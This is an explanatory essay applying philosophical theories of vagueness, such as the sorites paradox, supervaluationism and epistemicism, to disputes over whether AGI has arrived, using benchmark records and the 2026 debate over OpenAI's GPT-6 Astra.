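# Theories of vagueness applied to "AGI has arrived" and "the outcome was catastrophic"

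## What makes a word vague, and four accounts of it

In the philosophy of language, a word is vague if it has borderline cases and no evident sharp boundary. The usual examples are "heap", "bald", "tall" and "child". A million grains of sand in the right arrangement make a heap and one grain does not, but nobody can name the number at which heaps begin. Philosophers have worried about such words since the fourth century BC, because a short argument that needs only one vague word and ordinary logic reaches an absurd conclusion. The main theories of vagueness are rival explanations of what goes wrong in that argument.

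"AGI" and "catastrophe" are vague in the same way. "AGI" is short for artificial general intelligence, which means roughly a machine with the breadth of ability that people have. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, and Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and others made it common in the 2000s. Companies have since put "AGI" into contracts, legislators have put "catastrophic" into statutes, and people bet on when AGI will come. So it matters what would make "AGI has arrived" or "the outcome was catastrophic" true, and whether every such sentence must be true or false.

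### Borderline cases and ordinary ignorance

A borderline case is one to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, illustrates the condition about the facts with the male undergraduates of a single university, whose heights are all recorded in a table. Those over 220 cm are clearly tall and those under 150 cm clearly are not, but for some in between nobody knows what to say, even with the complete table. Now suppose the university's basketball team has a minimum height of about 183 cm, and an outsider doesn't know the exact figure. He won't know whether some of the students meet the minimum, but this is ordinary ignorance, which the coach could remove by telling him the figure, whereas nobody can supply such a figure for "tall".

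Some cases look borderline only because the means of checking are poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a murder suspect with an identical twin. Detectives could not always tell which twin was guilty until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. This is a relative borderline case, which a better method of inquiry can settle, whereas no method can settle an absolute one. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in a dictionary entry of 1902, attributed absolute cases to speakers' habits of language, which leave the matter open. A new AI system is often a relative borderline case on the day of its release because few people have tested it. The philosophical problem concerns cases that are still unclear after testing.

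### Ambiguity and generality

An ambiguous word has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may itself be vague or precise. "Child" can mean somebody's offspring, of any age, or a young person. A speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which he meant, without departing from the word's ordinary use. He cannot remove vagueness this way. Intending "child" to mean "person under eighteen" does not make it literally mean that, because the word does not have that exact meaning. He can lay down such a rule for a special purpose, but the rule adds to the word's ordinary meaning.

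Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, distinguished vagueness, ambiguity and generality using invented words for numbers. If the only rules for "nice" are that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not, the word is vague, because its meaning doesn't settle whether 14 is nice. If it instead has two complete rules, with cut-offs one number apart, it is ambiguous, because it has too much meaning rather than too little. If its only rule is that a number is nice if and only if it is above 15, it is neither vague nor ambiguous. It is just very general, because it covers infinitely many numbers without distinguishing between them.

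Even under the last rule, some questions may have no discoverable answer, such as whether infinitely many pairs of nice prime numbers differ by two. The difficulty there is in the arithmetic, because the word is perfectly sharp. People also often call a statement vague when they mean that it is general. A company that promises "major advances in the coming years" has mostly failed to be specific.

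Ambiguity and vagueness also call for different reactions in an argument. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, someone who believes that all bachelors are men loses no confidence on learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal, but someone who accepts that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" has to stop claiming to know that it is seaworthy. So when two people disagree about whether AGI has arrived, it helps to find out whether they mean the same thing by "AGI". If they don't, both may be right and neither has to change their mind. If they do, and the system in question is a borderline case, both should become less sure.

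### Why "AGI" is ambiguous as well as vague

Disputes about AGI involve both ambiguity and vagueness. OpenAI's 2018 charter applies the word to highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Others use it for a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can do, or for one that picks up unfamiliar skills as readily as a person does. A system that did most paid work better than the people who now do it, but needed thousands of attempts to learn a simple new game, would clearly be AGI in the first sense and clearly not in the last. A single vague meaning could not produce that result, because different ways of sharpening a vague word disagree only about its borderline cases.

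Choosing one definition of AGI removes the ambiguity but not the vagueness. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" suggests more than half, but that could be half of all tasks, jobs, hours or wages. Suppose everyone agrees to count tasks, and a system outperforms people at 55% of them while a human supervisor corrects one result in twenty. The definition does not settle whether this system is highly autonomous. If one correction in twenty results is too many, it is hard to see why one in twenty-one would not be. Further testing would not help, because the example already includes the test results.

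"Catastrophe" is vague along several dimensions at once: deaths, money, how far the damage spreads, how long it lasts, and whether anyone can undo it. Whether a man is tall depends only on his height, so any two men can be ranked by tallness even when nobody can say whether either is tall. Disasters cannot always be ranked this way. It is unclear, for example, whether a flood that kills 300 people in a region that recovers within two years is more catastrophic than an oil spill that kills nobody but ruins a fishing coast for fifty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives a parallel from colour, in which two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, and one cannot always say which is redder.

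To give "catastrophe" an exact meaning, one therefore has to choose a threshold and decide how to weigh lives, money and years against each other. The setting matters too, since 200 deaths are a much greater loss to a village of 250 than to a country of fifty million. "AGI" has some of the same problems, because breadth of ability, quality of work and independence need not increase together.

### The heap paradox

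Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the Megarian school, usually gets the credit for the argument. Its technical name is the sorites, from *soros*, the Greek for a heap. Its classic form, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, runs like this:

- One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
- If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not.
- If two grains do not make a heap, then three grains do not.
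- And so on, up to: if 999,999 grains do not make a heap, then a million grains do not.
- Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

The long run of "if" premises rests on what philosophers call tolerance, the principle that a difference as small as one grain never decides whether a vague word applies. The rest of the argument consists of 999,999 uses of modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer B from A and "if A, then B". Nobody doubts a single use of this rule. One can also run the argument downwards, starting from the truth that a million grains make a heap and taking one away at a time, until a single grain makes a heap. Just accepting the conclusion therefore does not solve the problem, because anyone who accepts the argument in both directions has to say that every number of grains both makes a heap and does not.

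The obvious reply is to deny tolerance, and there is a good independent case for doing so. The logician George Boolos pointed out that tolerance, taken strictly, leads to absurd claims. Applied to "child", it implies that if a one-day-old human being is a child, so is one who is 36,500 days old, or about a hundred years. But a third principle makes the denial hard to accept. Bivalence is the principle that every statement is either true or false. Suppose that "*n* grains make a heap" is true or false for every number *n*. It is false for one grain and true for a million, so there must be a smallest number of grains that makes a heap. "Heap" would then have a boundary sharp to a single grain, which it seems not to have.

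Bivalence is easy to confuse with the law of excluded middle, the logical law that every statement of the form "P or not P" holds. By excluded middle, "the man is tall or he is not tall" is true. Bivalence requires each part of that sentence to be true or false on its own. One can accept excluded middle and still reject bivalence.

### Four verdicts on a man of middling height

Mahtani's example with undergraduates is a smaller version of the paradox. A man of 200 cm is tall, and if a man of any given height is tall, so is a man 0.1 cm shorter. Applying the second premise a thousand times leads to the conclusion that a man of 100 cm is tall. The series includes a man of 177 cm, and it is unclear whether he is tall.

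Supervaluationists such as Fine consider the ways of making "tall" exact that preserve its clear cases, called admissible precisifications. The cut-off could be 176 cm, 177.2 cm or 177.3 cm, for example, but not 100 cm. A statement is true if it is true on all admissible precisifications (supertrue), and false if it is false on all of them. "A man of 177 cm is tall" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false, and bivalence fails. Excluded middle still holds, because "he is tall or he is not" is true wherever the cut-off is. The general tolerance premise is false, because every precisification has a cut-off that breaks it. Yet no statement that the cut-off is at a particular height is true. Critics object that this allows an "or" statement to be true when neither half is.

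Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, keep classical logic. They hold that the statement about the man of 177 cm is either true or false, but nobody can find out which. On their view the tolerance premise is false, because some exact height separates tall men from the rest. Williamson argues that the boundary depends on how all speakers use "tall", in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. He adds that knowledge needs a margin for error, so nobody can know that a man is tall unless men of very nearly his height are tall too. Mahtani raises the natural objection that people made the word up and never stipulated a boundary, so it is unclear what could have placed it at 177.2 cm and not at 177.3.

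Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. Suppose the truth of "he is tall" falls evenly from 1 at 190 cm to 0 at 165 cm. The statement is then true to degree 0.48 of the man who is 177 cm. Each step of 0.1 cm within that range lowers the degree by 0.004, and on one common way of calculating it, the "if" premise for that step is true to degree 0.996. Degree theorists disagree about what fails in the paradox. Some reject the premises, which are very nearly but not wholly true. Others, such as Kenton Machina, reject the reasoning, because tiny losses of truth add up over a long chain. Degree theory replaces the epistemicist's sharp cutoff with a gradual change, but that change still starts and ends at exact heights, and it is fair to ask why those should be exact, or where the numbers came from.

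Contextualists hold that the boundary of a vague word shifts with context. A man of 177 cm may count as tall when somebody needs a tin from a high shelf but not when somebody is picking a basketball team, so "he is tall" is true in some contexts and false in others. They add that smaller shifts happen within a single conversation. Hans Kamp, who founded the approach in 1981, argued that each tolerance step is true in the context in which a speaker considers it, since someone who has just called one man tall can hardly refuse the word to another 0.1 cm shorter. Only the general premise, which combines all the steps, is false. Fara's *Shifting sands* (2000) ties the shifts to interests. On this account, "expensive" means costing significantly more than the norm, and what counts as significant depends on what one cares about. The boundary is usually compared to the horizon, which recedes as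 one approaches it. Opponents reply that one can fix the context and state the paradox again.

There are other accounts besides these four. Peter Unger once argued that vague words strictly apply to nothing, so that not even the man of 200 cm is tall, and subvaluationists call a borderline statement both true and false. Most theories also face the problem that the edge of the borderline region looks as blurred as the boundary the region was meant to replace.

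### Forecasting questions

Within one fixed setting, none of the four theories gives a speaker grounds for answering "yes" rather than "no" about the man of 177 cm. This hardly matters in conversation, where one can call him tallish and move on, but it matters for forecasting questions, which normally have to be settled as Yes or No. A forecasting question, such as "Will AGI arrive before 1 January 2030?", is about a future event, and people answer it with a probability. Websites such as Metaculus collect these probabilities. On a prediction market such as Manifold, people trade shares that pay out if the answer is yes, and the price works as a probability. After the date has passed, somebody settles the question using written rules called resolution criteria.

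A forecasting question needs a deadline because no amount of waiting can refute "AGI will arrive" without one. It needs a yes-or-no answer so that forecasts can be scored. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Over many questions, such scores show whose probabilities deserve trust. But if the event is a borderline case, the formula still needs a number for the outcome, and further facts about the event will not determine it.

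Question writers usually deal with this in advance by replacing the vague word with something a stranger could check, such as a score on a named test. Like the basketball coach, they can set whatever minimum they like. But as with any stipulation, this changes the question. Forecasters are now estimating when a machine will pass the test, and anyone who wants to know when AGI will arrive has to judge separately how close the two events are.

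## Can AGI have a date if progress comes in small steps?

A forecasting question with a deadline presupposes that AGI either will or will not have arrived by then. But AI systems improve a little at a time, and there may be no particular day when AGI first exists. This is the heap paradox with successive AI models in place of grains of wheat, and it is easy to draw too strong a conclusion from it.

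### The record-holders since GPT-4

The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from over fifty benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score for each model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 125.8 and held the lead for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the lead after it, up to June 2026, the last of them OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.3. These later models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

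Over those 17 steps the record rose by 35.5 points, or about two points a step. The largest step, 6.6 points, came in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In October 2025 GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only half a point. Epoch AI's estimates have error margins of several points, so a gap like that could be noise, and old scores change slightly whenever it recalculates the index. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Epoch AI had ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, with 161 points against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, but GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 in the table that goes with the count of 17 leaders.

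METR, another research organisation, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates that the horizon has grown from a few minutes for GPT-4 to many hours for the strongest models of 2026.

### The sorites argument for AGI

With the record-holders in a row, the argument runs like this:

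- GPT-4 is not AGI.
- If one record-holder is not AGI, then the next one, which scores at most seven points more, is not AGI either.
- Therefore no later record-holder is AGI.

The second premise is the tolerance principle from the heap paradox. It is appealing because no step this small seems able to turn a non-AGI into an AGI. If the series stops at GPT-5.5 Pro, the argument is hardly a paradox, because plenty of people believe its conclusion on other grounds. It becomes one only if new models keep setting records by small margins until one does every intellectual job as well as the best people in it, learns new jobs as fast as they do, and needs no supervision. The same two premises would imply that this last machine is not AGI, but if it isn't, it is hard to see what would be.

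If someone objects that GPT-4 was already AGI, the series can start with a spam filter instead. A better objection is that seven points is a big step, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, whereas one grain is a millionth of a million-grain heap. But the argument does not depend on Epoch AI's units. With METR's measure, the steps can be in minutes, so that if a machine that manages tasks of a given length is not AGI, neither is one that manages tasks a minute longer. Companies also save copies of a model while they train it. In principle, a company could save one every second, from a network that can do nothing up to the last machine in the series, and no user could tell two neighbouring copies apart.

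### "Never", "always" and "no date"

Taken at face value, the conclusion is that AGI never arrives, however good the machines get. George Boolos's reply to the version about childhood works here too. Applied often enough, the second premise implies that if GPT-4 is not AGI, then neither is the last machine, and believing that is much worse than believing that some small step mattered. Peter Unger, who thought that vague words strictly apply to nothing, could have accepted the conclusion, but he would have had to say the same about heaps and children, so he would have learned nothing about AI in particular. Someone may also think that AGI will never arrive because progress will stall, but that is a claim about chips, data and methods, and the sorites argument has no bearing on it.

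Running the argument backwards gives the opposite result, that AGI was always here. The last machine is AGI, so the model just before it is AGI, and so on back to GPT-4, the spam filter and the pocket calculator. This version fails for the same reason. People who say that ChatGPT was already AGI in 2022 usually argue instead that it was general in a way no earlier system was, so their claim depends on what "general" means.

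The claim that AGI has no date is harder to dismiss, because it can mean either that no exact day is the right one or that the arrival can't be dated even roughly. A woman born in 1990 was a child in 1997 and was not a child in 2015. Nobody can name the day she stopped being a child, but she plainly stopped between those years. Likewise, if GPT-4 was not AGI in March 2023 and a machine that clearly is AGI appears in 2040, then AGI arrived between 2023 and 2040. One can narrow this period from both ends until it becomes unclear whether the model at the edge is still a clear case. The edges of the period are therefore vague too, but anyone who wants to be safe can choose a wider period.

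A period of arrival answers many questions about timing. If the period runs from 2027 to 2033, AGI had not arrived by 2025 and will have arrived by 2040. Only questions about dates within the period lack an obvious answer.

Whether there is also an exact day depends on one's theory of vagueness. Epistemicists and supervaluationists both accept that some record-holder is the first AGI, although neither can name it. Another option is to adopt intuitionistic logic, a proposal that Roy Sorensen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces to Hilary Putnam. In this logic, "not every step is harmless" does not entail "some step does the harm", so one can reject the premise that every step is harmless without having to say that there is a first AGI.

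Epistemicists have an argument about betting that also applies to dates. Suppose someone agrees that AGI arrived between 2023 and 2040, but bets against each month in that period. The bettor cannot win every bet, because AGI must have arrived in one of those months. A bookmaker could demand payment without knowing which bet the bettor had lost. So the bettor should have given each month some small chance of being the month AGI arrived. This argument assumes that each bet has a winner, which the other theories dispute. Hartry Field takes nearly the opposite view and denies that a rational person can fear having just passed the threshold of old age. It does seem strange to worry that a model became AGI between one second of its training and the next.

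Progress in small steps does not by itself rule out an exact date for AGI. At most, it supports the weaker conclusion that nobody could have a good reason to pick one day over the days next to it.

### Gaps between releases, and jumps on tests

This conclusion also holds only if the steps are in fact small. Companies release models on particular days, and outsiders don't see the copies saved during training. If every available system was clearly not AGI on Monday, and a company released one that clearly was on Tuesday, everyone could date AGI's public arrival to Tuesday. For part of that system's training, though, no one could have said whether it was AGI yet. Whether the public arrival has a clear date therefore depends on the gaps in ability between releases. An average gain of two points, with a new leader about every seven weeks, suggests that these gaps have been modest so far.

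But an average over fifty tests can hide large jumps on single tests. On ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, an AI system has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. People solve nearly all of the games. By the foundation's count, the best model at the test's release scored about half of one per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The model was the same both times, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out, so the 37-point difference came from how the testers ran it.

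A score can also jump when the ability behind it rises smoothly. If solving a game takes 20 correct decisions in a row, and each decision is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of solving the game is *p* to the power of 20. This is about 1% at *p* = 0.80, 12% at 0.90, 36% at 0.95, and 67% at 0.98. The example does not establish that this happened with ARC-AGI-3, but it is a reason not to infer a sudden change in a system from a sudden change in its score.

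Even if the jump was real, and models took six months to gain the ability to learn unfamiliar games, this would give a fairly good date for only one ability. AGI is supposed to involve many abilities, and they do not all improve together.

### Uneven abilities

The main argument of a 2026 essay by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, is that there may be long gaps between the dates when different definitions of AGI are met. AI abilities have turned out "highly jagged", meaning that a system can be far above people at one task and far below them at the next. If machines had instead progressed from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, she argues, most definitions would have been met at about the same time, and the differences between them would not have mattered much.

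Toner compares the concept of AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When people started to speak of AGI in the early 2000s, existing systems each did one thing, such as detecting credit card fraud, so pointing towards the cloud was good enough. Now the best systems are inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. Serious people said in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had been achieved, while others thought it was a decade or more away. Toner advises people to stop using the word for most purposes.

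Much of what she describes is ambiguity, since her definitions give "AGI" different meanings. But unevenness would cause trouble even if everyone agreed on a single meaning. Suppose we score systems on two things, the percentage of intellectual tasks they do as well as a professional and the percentage of their results that need no human correction. System P scores 95 and 70, and system Q scores 78 and 80. We could make "AGI" exact by requiring at least 75 on both, and then Q is AGI and P is not. We could instead require an average of at least 80, and then P, with 82.5, is AGI and Q, with 79, is not. Such a reversal cannot happen with "tall", which depends on height alone.

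With several scores, there are also many ways to build a sorites series. One can raise the first score a point at a time and then the second, reverse that order, or alternate between them. Each route leads from clear non-cases to clear cases, but the routes pass through different borderline cases, which together fill a region instead of a stretch of a line. There is no common measure of how far along a system is. Real progress follows one of these routes, and a lopsided one can make the period of arrival very long. A system that scored 100 for breadth while its reliability stayed at 60 for ten years would meet the averaging rule throughout but never the rule that requires 75 on both.

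Epoch AI's index puts all models in a single order only because its staff chose which tests to include and how to combine them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has suggested another way to get a single measure. In an interview transcribed by the website Versolexis, he expected AGI to still be jagged, but with a high "floor" across almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This measures a system only by its worst ability, and how bad that is depends on how finely one divides up the tasks. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that he was very confident an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that GPT-6 Astra cannot. If the floor includes every task that somebody can think of, one odd failure is enough to keep a machine from being AGI. Brockman's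 "almost" avoids this, but it is vague. Walsh also doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general.

### People who deny that there is a moment

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the arrival of AGI to driving into the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver coming from Sacramento passes farms, then scattered suburbs, then more or less continuous city. The Bay Area has no natural starting point along the road, but a driver on the Bay Bridge is certainly in it. Officials who need a line can use the borders of the region's nine counties, and a driver crosses such a border at a definite time. That line is useful for administration, but few people would think the Bay Area really starts there.

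The comparison fits the idea of a period of arrival well, but it is a little too reassuring. Any two drivers on a motorway can agree who is further along because it has only one dimension, whereas one AI model can be ahead of another in some abilities and behind in others. People have also been to San Francisco, but nobody has seen where the series of AI models leads, so we cannot be sure how far it is from AGI or even that it will reach it.

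Brockman said something similar when he presented Astra in September 2026. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". According to Information Age, he also said that people looking back in a couple of years would date its creation to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. Whether or not he was right about Astra, an approximate date is at least the right sort of answer, because a vague word can start to apply at an approximate time.

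The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and it changed the world at once. They expect AGI to have neither feature, because abilities increase without any particular level being special, and new technologies such as electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy. They also point out that whether a system meets OpenAI's definition, which is about outperforming people at most economically valuable work, depends on more than the system itself. For example, whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients. A change in the law could therefore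 make a system start or stop meeting the definition.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is different from the sorites. One could accept that there is an exact first AGI and still agree with them that nothing much would happen on the day. A change can also be both gradual and enormous, as the Industrial Revolution was. But their argument does give a reason to think that any exact date would be arbitrary. If some level of ability had sudden effects, we could use those effects to choose the date, and without them it is hard to see what else we would use. They allow that people could decide in retrospect that a system had been AGI, so they do not deny that AGI might have an approximate date.

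Their claim that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for anybody is less convincing. A declaration can matter because people have attached consequences to the word in advance, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in a contract. It would then matter in the way a county line does when it determines which taxes people owe.

### Automated AI research as a threshold

Some boundaries that look arbitrary are not. Sorensen notes that one can find where a snake's tail begins by following the ribs to where they stop, even though the question sounds like a joke about vagueness. Israel Scheffler took such cases to show that people should never conclude that a question has no answer, since they may give up looking too early. Perhaps some feature less obvious than a test score also marks where AGI begins.

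The best candidate for a threshold is probably the full automation of AI research. Toner lists it among the specific milestones that people should name instead of AGI, because it could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. One reason it is attractive as a threshold is that any work still done by people would be a bottleneck. Suppose machines do their share of the research a hundred times as fast as people. If people still do half of the work, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If they do a tenth of it, research goes about nine times as fast, and if they do a hundredth, about fifty times. Automating that last hundredth would make it a hundred times as fast. About half of the total gain would therefore come at the very end, and a company would surely notice.

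A smooth quantity can also have a sharp threshold in its effects. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and dies out if each infects fewer. A small change in that average, from 0.9 to 1.1, turns a shrinking epidemic into a growing one. If AI research works the same way, there could be a point after which each improvement brings about a further one at least as large. There would be a good reason to date AGI to that point, even if all the steps leading up to it were small.

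It is uncertain whether AI research works this way. Kapoor and Narayanan expect bottlenecks such as the cost of computing and the need to collect real-world data to remain even after AI replaces human researchers. But they concede that they could be wrong, that recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself repeatedly) might produce real discontinuities, and that early warning systems for it would be worth having.

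Their stronger objection is that this is not what definitions of AGI describe. A machine might run AI research alone but be hopeless at teaching children or managing a hotel. Another might do most jobs well but be unable to improve its own design. Calling the first "AGI" but not the second reclassifies clear cases, or something close to them, rather than merely settling borderline ones. People who care about runaway progress do better to ask about it directly, as Toner recommends. "Full automation" would still have borderline cases, such as a laboratory where one manager approves the budget every month. But the epidemic-like threshold, if it exists, is a fact about the world rather than about the meaning of a word, so people could in principle estimate its date as they estimate when an epidemic started to grow.

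### The forced march

Rejecting the second premise of the sorites argument does not remove every difficulty. Imagine that an examiner shows a speaker the models one at a time, starting with GPT-4, and asks whether each is AGI. The speaker knows all the relevant facts and has to answer every time. She begins with "no", but she cannot sensibly say "no" to the last machine. Since there are finitely many models, there must be a first one at which she stops saying "no". She then treats that model differently from the one just before it, without being able to point to a difference that justifies this. The philosopher Terence Horgan called this the forced march in the 1990s.

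The forced march is about what a speaker does, so she cannot escape it by rejecting a premise. Even if she is convinced that tolerance is false, she still has to answer the next question. Letting her say "unclear" does not help, because she then has to switch from "no" to "unclear" at some model. She could do better by answering with a number that rises gradually from 0 to 1, which is one attraction of treating AGI as a matter of degree, but there is still a first model to which she gives more than 0.

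Her switch is not evidence of a boundary in the meaning of "AGI". Another competent speaker may switch three models earlier, and experiments with colours suggest that she may switch at a different point if she goes through the series backwards. An epistemicist would say that she cannot know whether she switched in the right place. A supervaluationist would say that she may switch anywhere among the borderline cases, as long as she does not claim to have discovered something. If she may refuse to answer, she can stop when she reaches models she thinks are borderline, and stopping there would not show that she doesn't know the word.

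AI companies are in a somewhat similar position. New leading models appear every couple of months, and reporters can ask the companies the question again at each launch. Brockman's answers in September 2026 are what one would expect from a speaker in the middle of the series. He told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When they asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he said neither yes nor no and called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

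## Had AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra? Truth across rival definitions

Brockman avoided a formal declaration at the briefing on 3 September 2026, but he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that AGI had arrived, and a well-known critic attacked the announcement within hours. Everyone could look up the model's test results, so the dispute was largely about what a machine has to do to count as AGI. Supervaluationists claim they can work out what is true in such a dispute without choosing among the definitions.

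### The claims and the replies

Brockman hedged his opinion. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he left it "up to the reader to decide" whether Astra qualified. Fortune (2026) reported that he told reporters AGI had come in bits and pieces, instead of in the single moment he had once expected, and that it was "reasonable" to call Astra the first. He was even less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". He thought OpenAI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among those models.

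In a post on X, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" without hedging or saying what he meant by AGI. He also noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, congratulated the team and said 400,000 more chips were coming. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such declaration of the year, and that he had cited the popularity of AI agents the first time.

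The critic was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted the industry's claims. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the research and advisory firm Forrester, quotes his reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus called the announcement an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

On 10 September the AGI Society, which is linked to the field's academic conference and journal, published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, its table has evidence only from earlier GPT models. It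 also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. OpenAI had just announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The comparison wrongly attributes "I do think we're there" to the Stratechery interview, whose transcript does not contain the sentence.

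### True on every way of drawing the line

Fine's 1975 paper is the classic statement of supervaluationism as a theory of vagueness, and Rosanna Keefe's *Theories of Vagueness* (2000) is its best-known book-length defence. The theory starts from ordinary use, which settles some cases and leaves others open. In ordinary use, a pocket calculator is not AGI, but a machine would be if it did all intellectual work better than any person, learned new jobs faster and needed no supervision.

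Under any one admissible precisification, every sentence containing the word is either true or false, and classical logic applies. A sentence is supertrue if it is true under all of them, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither true nor false. Suppose the only admissible ways of making "AGI" exact require a system to match professionals on 70%, 80% or 90% of intellectual tasks. "This system is AGI" is then supertrue of a system that manages 95% and false of one that manages 60%. It is neither true nor false of a system that manages 85%, because it is true under two precisifications and false under the third.

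On this view, the sentence has no truth value in the middle case because speakers have never decided what to say about it, so there is nothing for anyone to be ignorant of. This would explain why nobody can find out whether a borderline statement is true, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes as one of the theory's attractions.

### Seven definitions of AGI

Many published definitions of AGI could be used instead of invented percentages. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) sorts them by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or must be able to learn them, and by which tasks matter: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. It concludes that neither industry nor academia has a settled meaning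 for the term.

Under OpenAI's charter, Astra would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work to count as AGI. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whole workflows. Neither test samples the economy, so the 41.4% score does not show that Astra falls short of "most". Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* reports that OpenAI's launch material contained no single figure that would settle the question, even for GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks.

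Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed ranked levels of AGI. A system at the "Competent" level does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, has defined AGI more loosely as the ability to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" (quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues).

In August 2025, Forrester defined AGI as software that acts autonomously towards goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. The lowest of its four stages, "competent AGI", works within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester's analysts decided that Astra had just reached that stage. Astra wrote its own program libraries while playing the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which they counted as tool-building. It also learned during the games, but lost what it had learned at the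 end of each run. The analysts called collaboration "the thin leg" because current models can clarify a goal through conversation but cannot adapt to a person over months as a colleague does.

Marcus drew up a list of ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They specified that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of a system's generality. One task is to write a book of Pulitzer Prize quality.

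The last two definitions come from interviews in Musser's *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI came with the first large language models, because a machine that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. He and Peter Norvig said so in a 2023 essay, and a comment in *Nature* in February 2026 also argued that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, who helped build the field of AGI research, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much better from far less text and wouldn't use vast amounts of computing power to answer a simple question.

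| Definition | What it requires | Astra in September 2026 | Would more testing settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, through language | Meets | Already clear |
| Forrester, lowest stage | Some learning, collaboration and tool-building, under close supervision | Meets, barely, by Forrester's own scoring | Partly, as collaboration has no pass mark |
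| DeepMind, "Competent" | Level of the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Not tested as a whole | Mostly, though "wide range" is vague |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Not tested as a whole | Only if the result is not close |
| Marcus and Brundage | At least eight of ten set tasks | Not tested as a set | Mostly, though some tasks need a jury |
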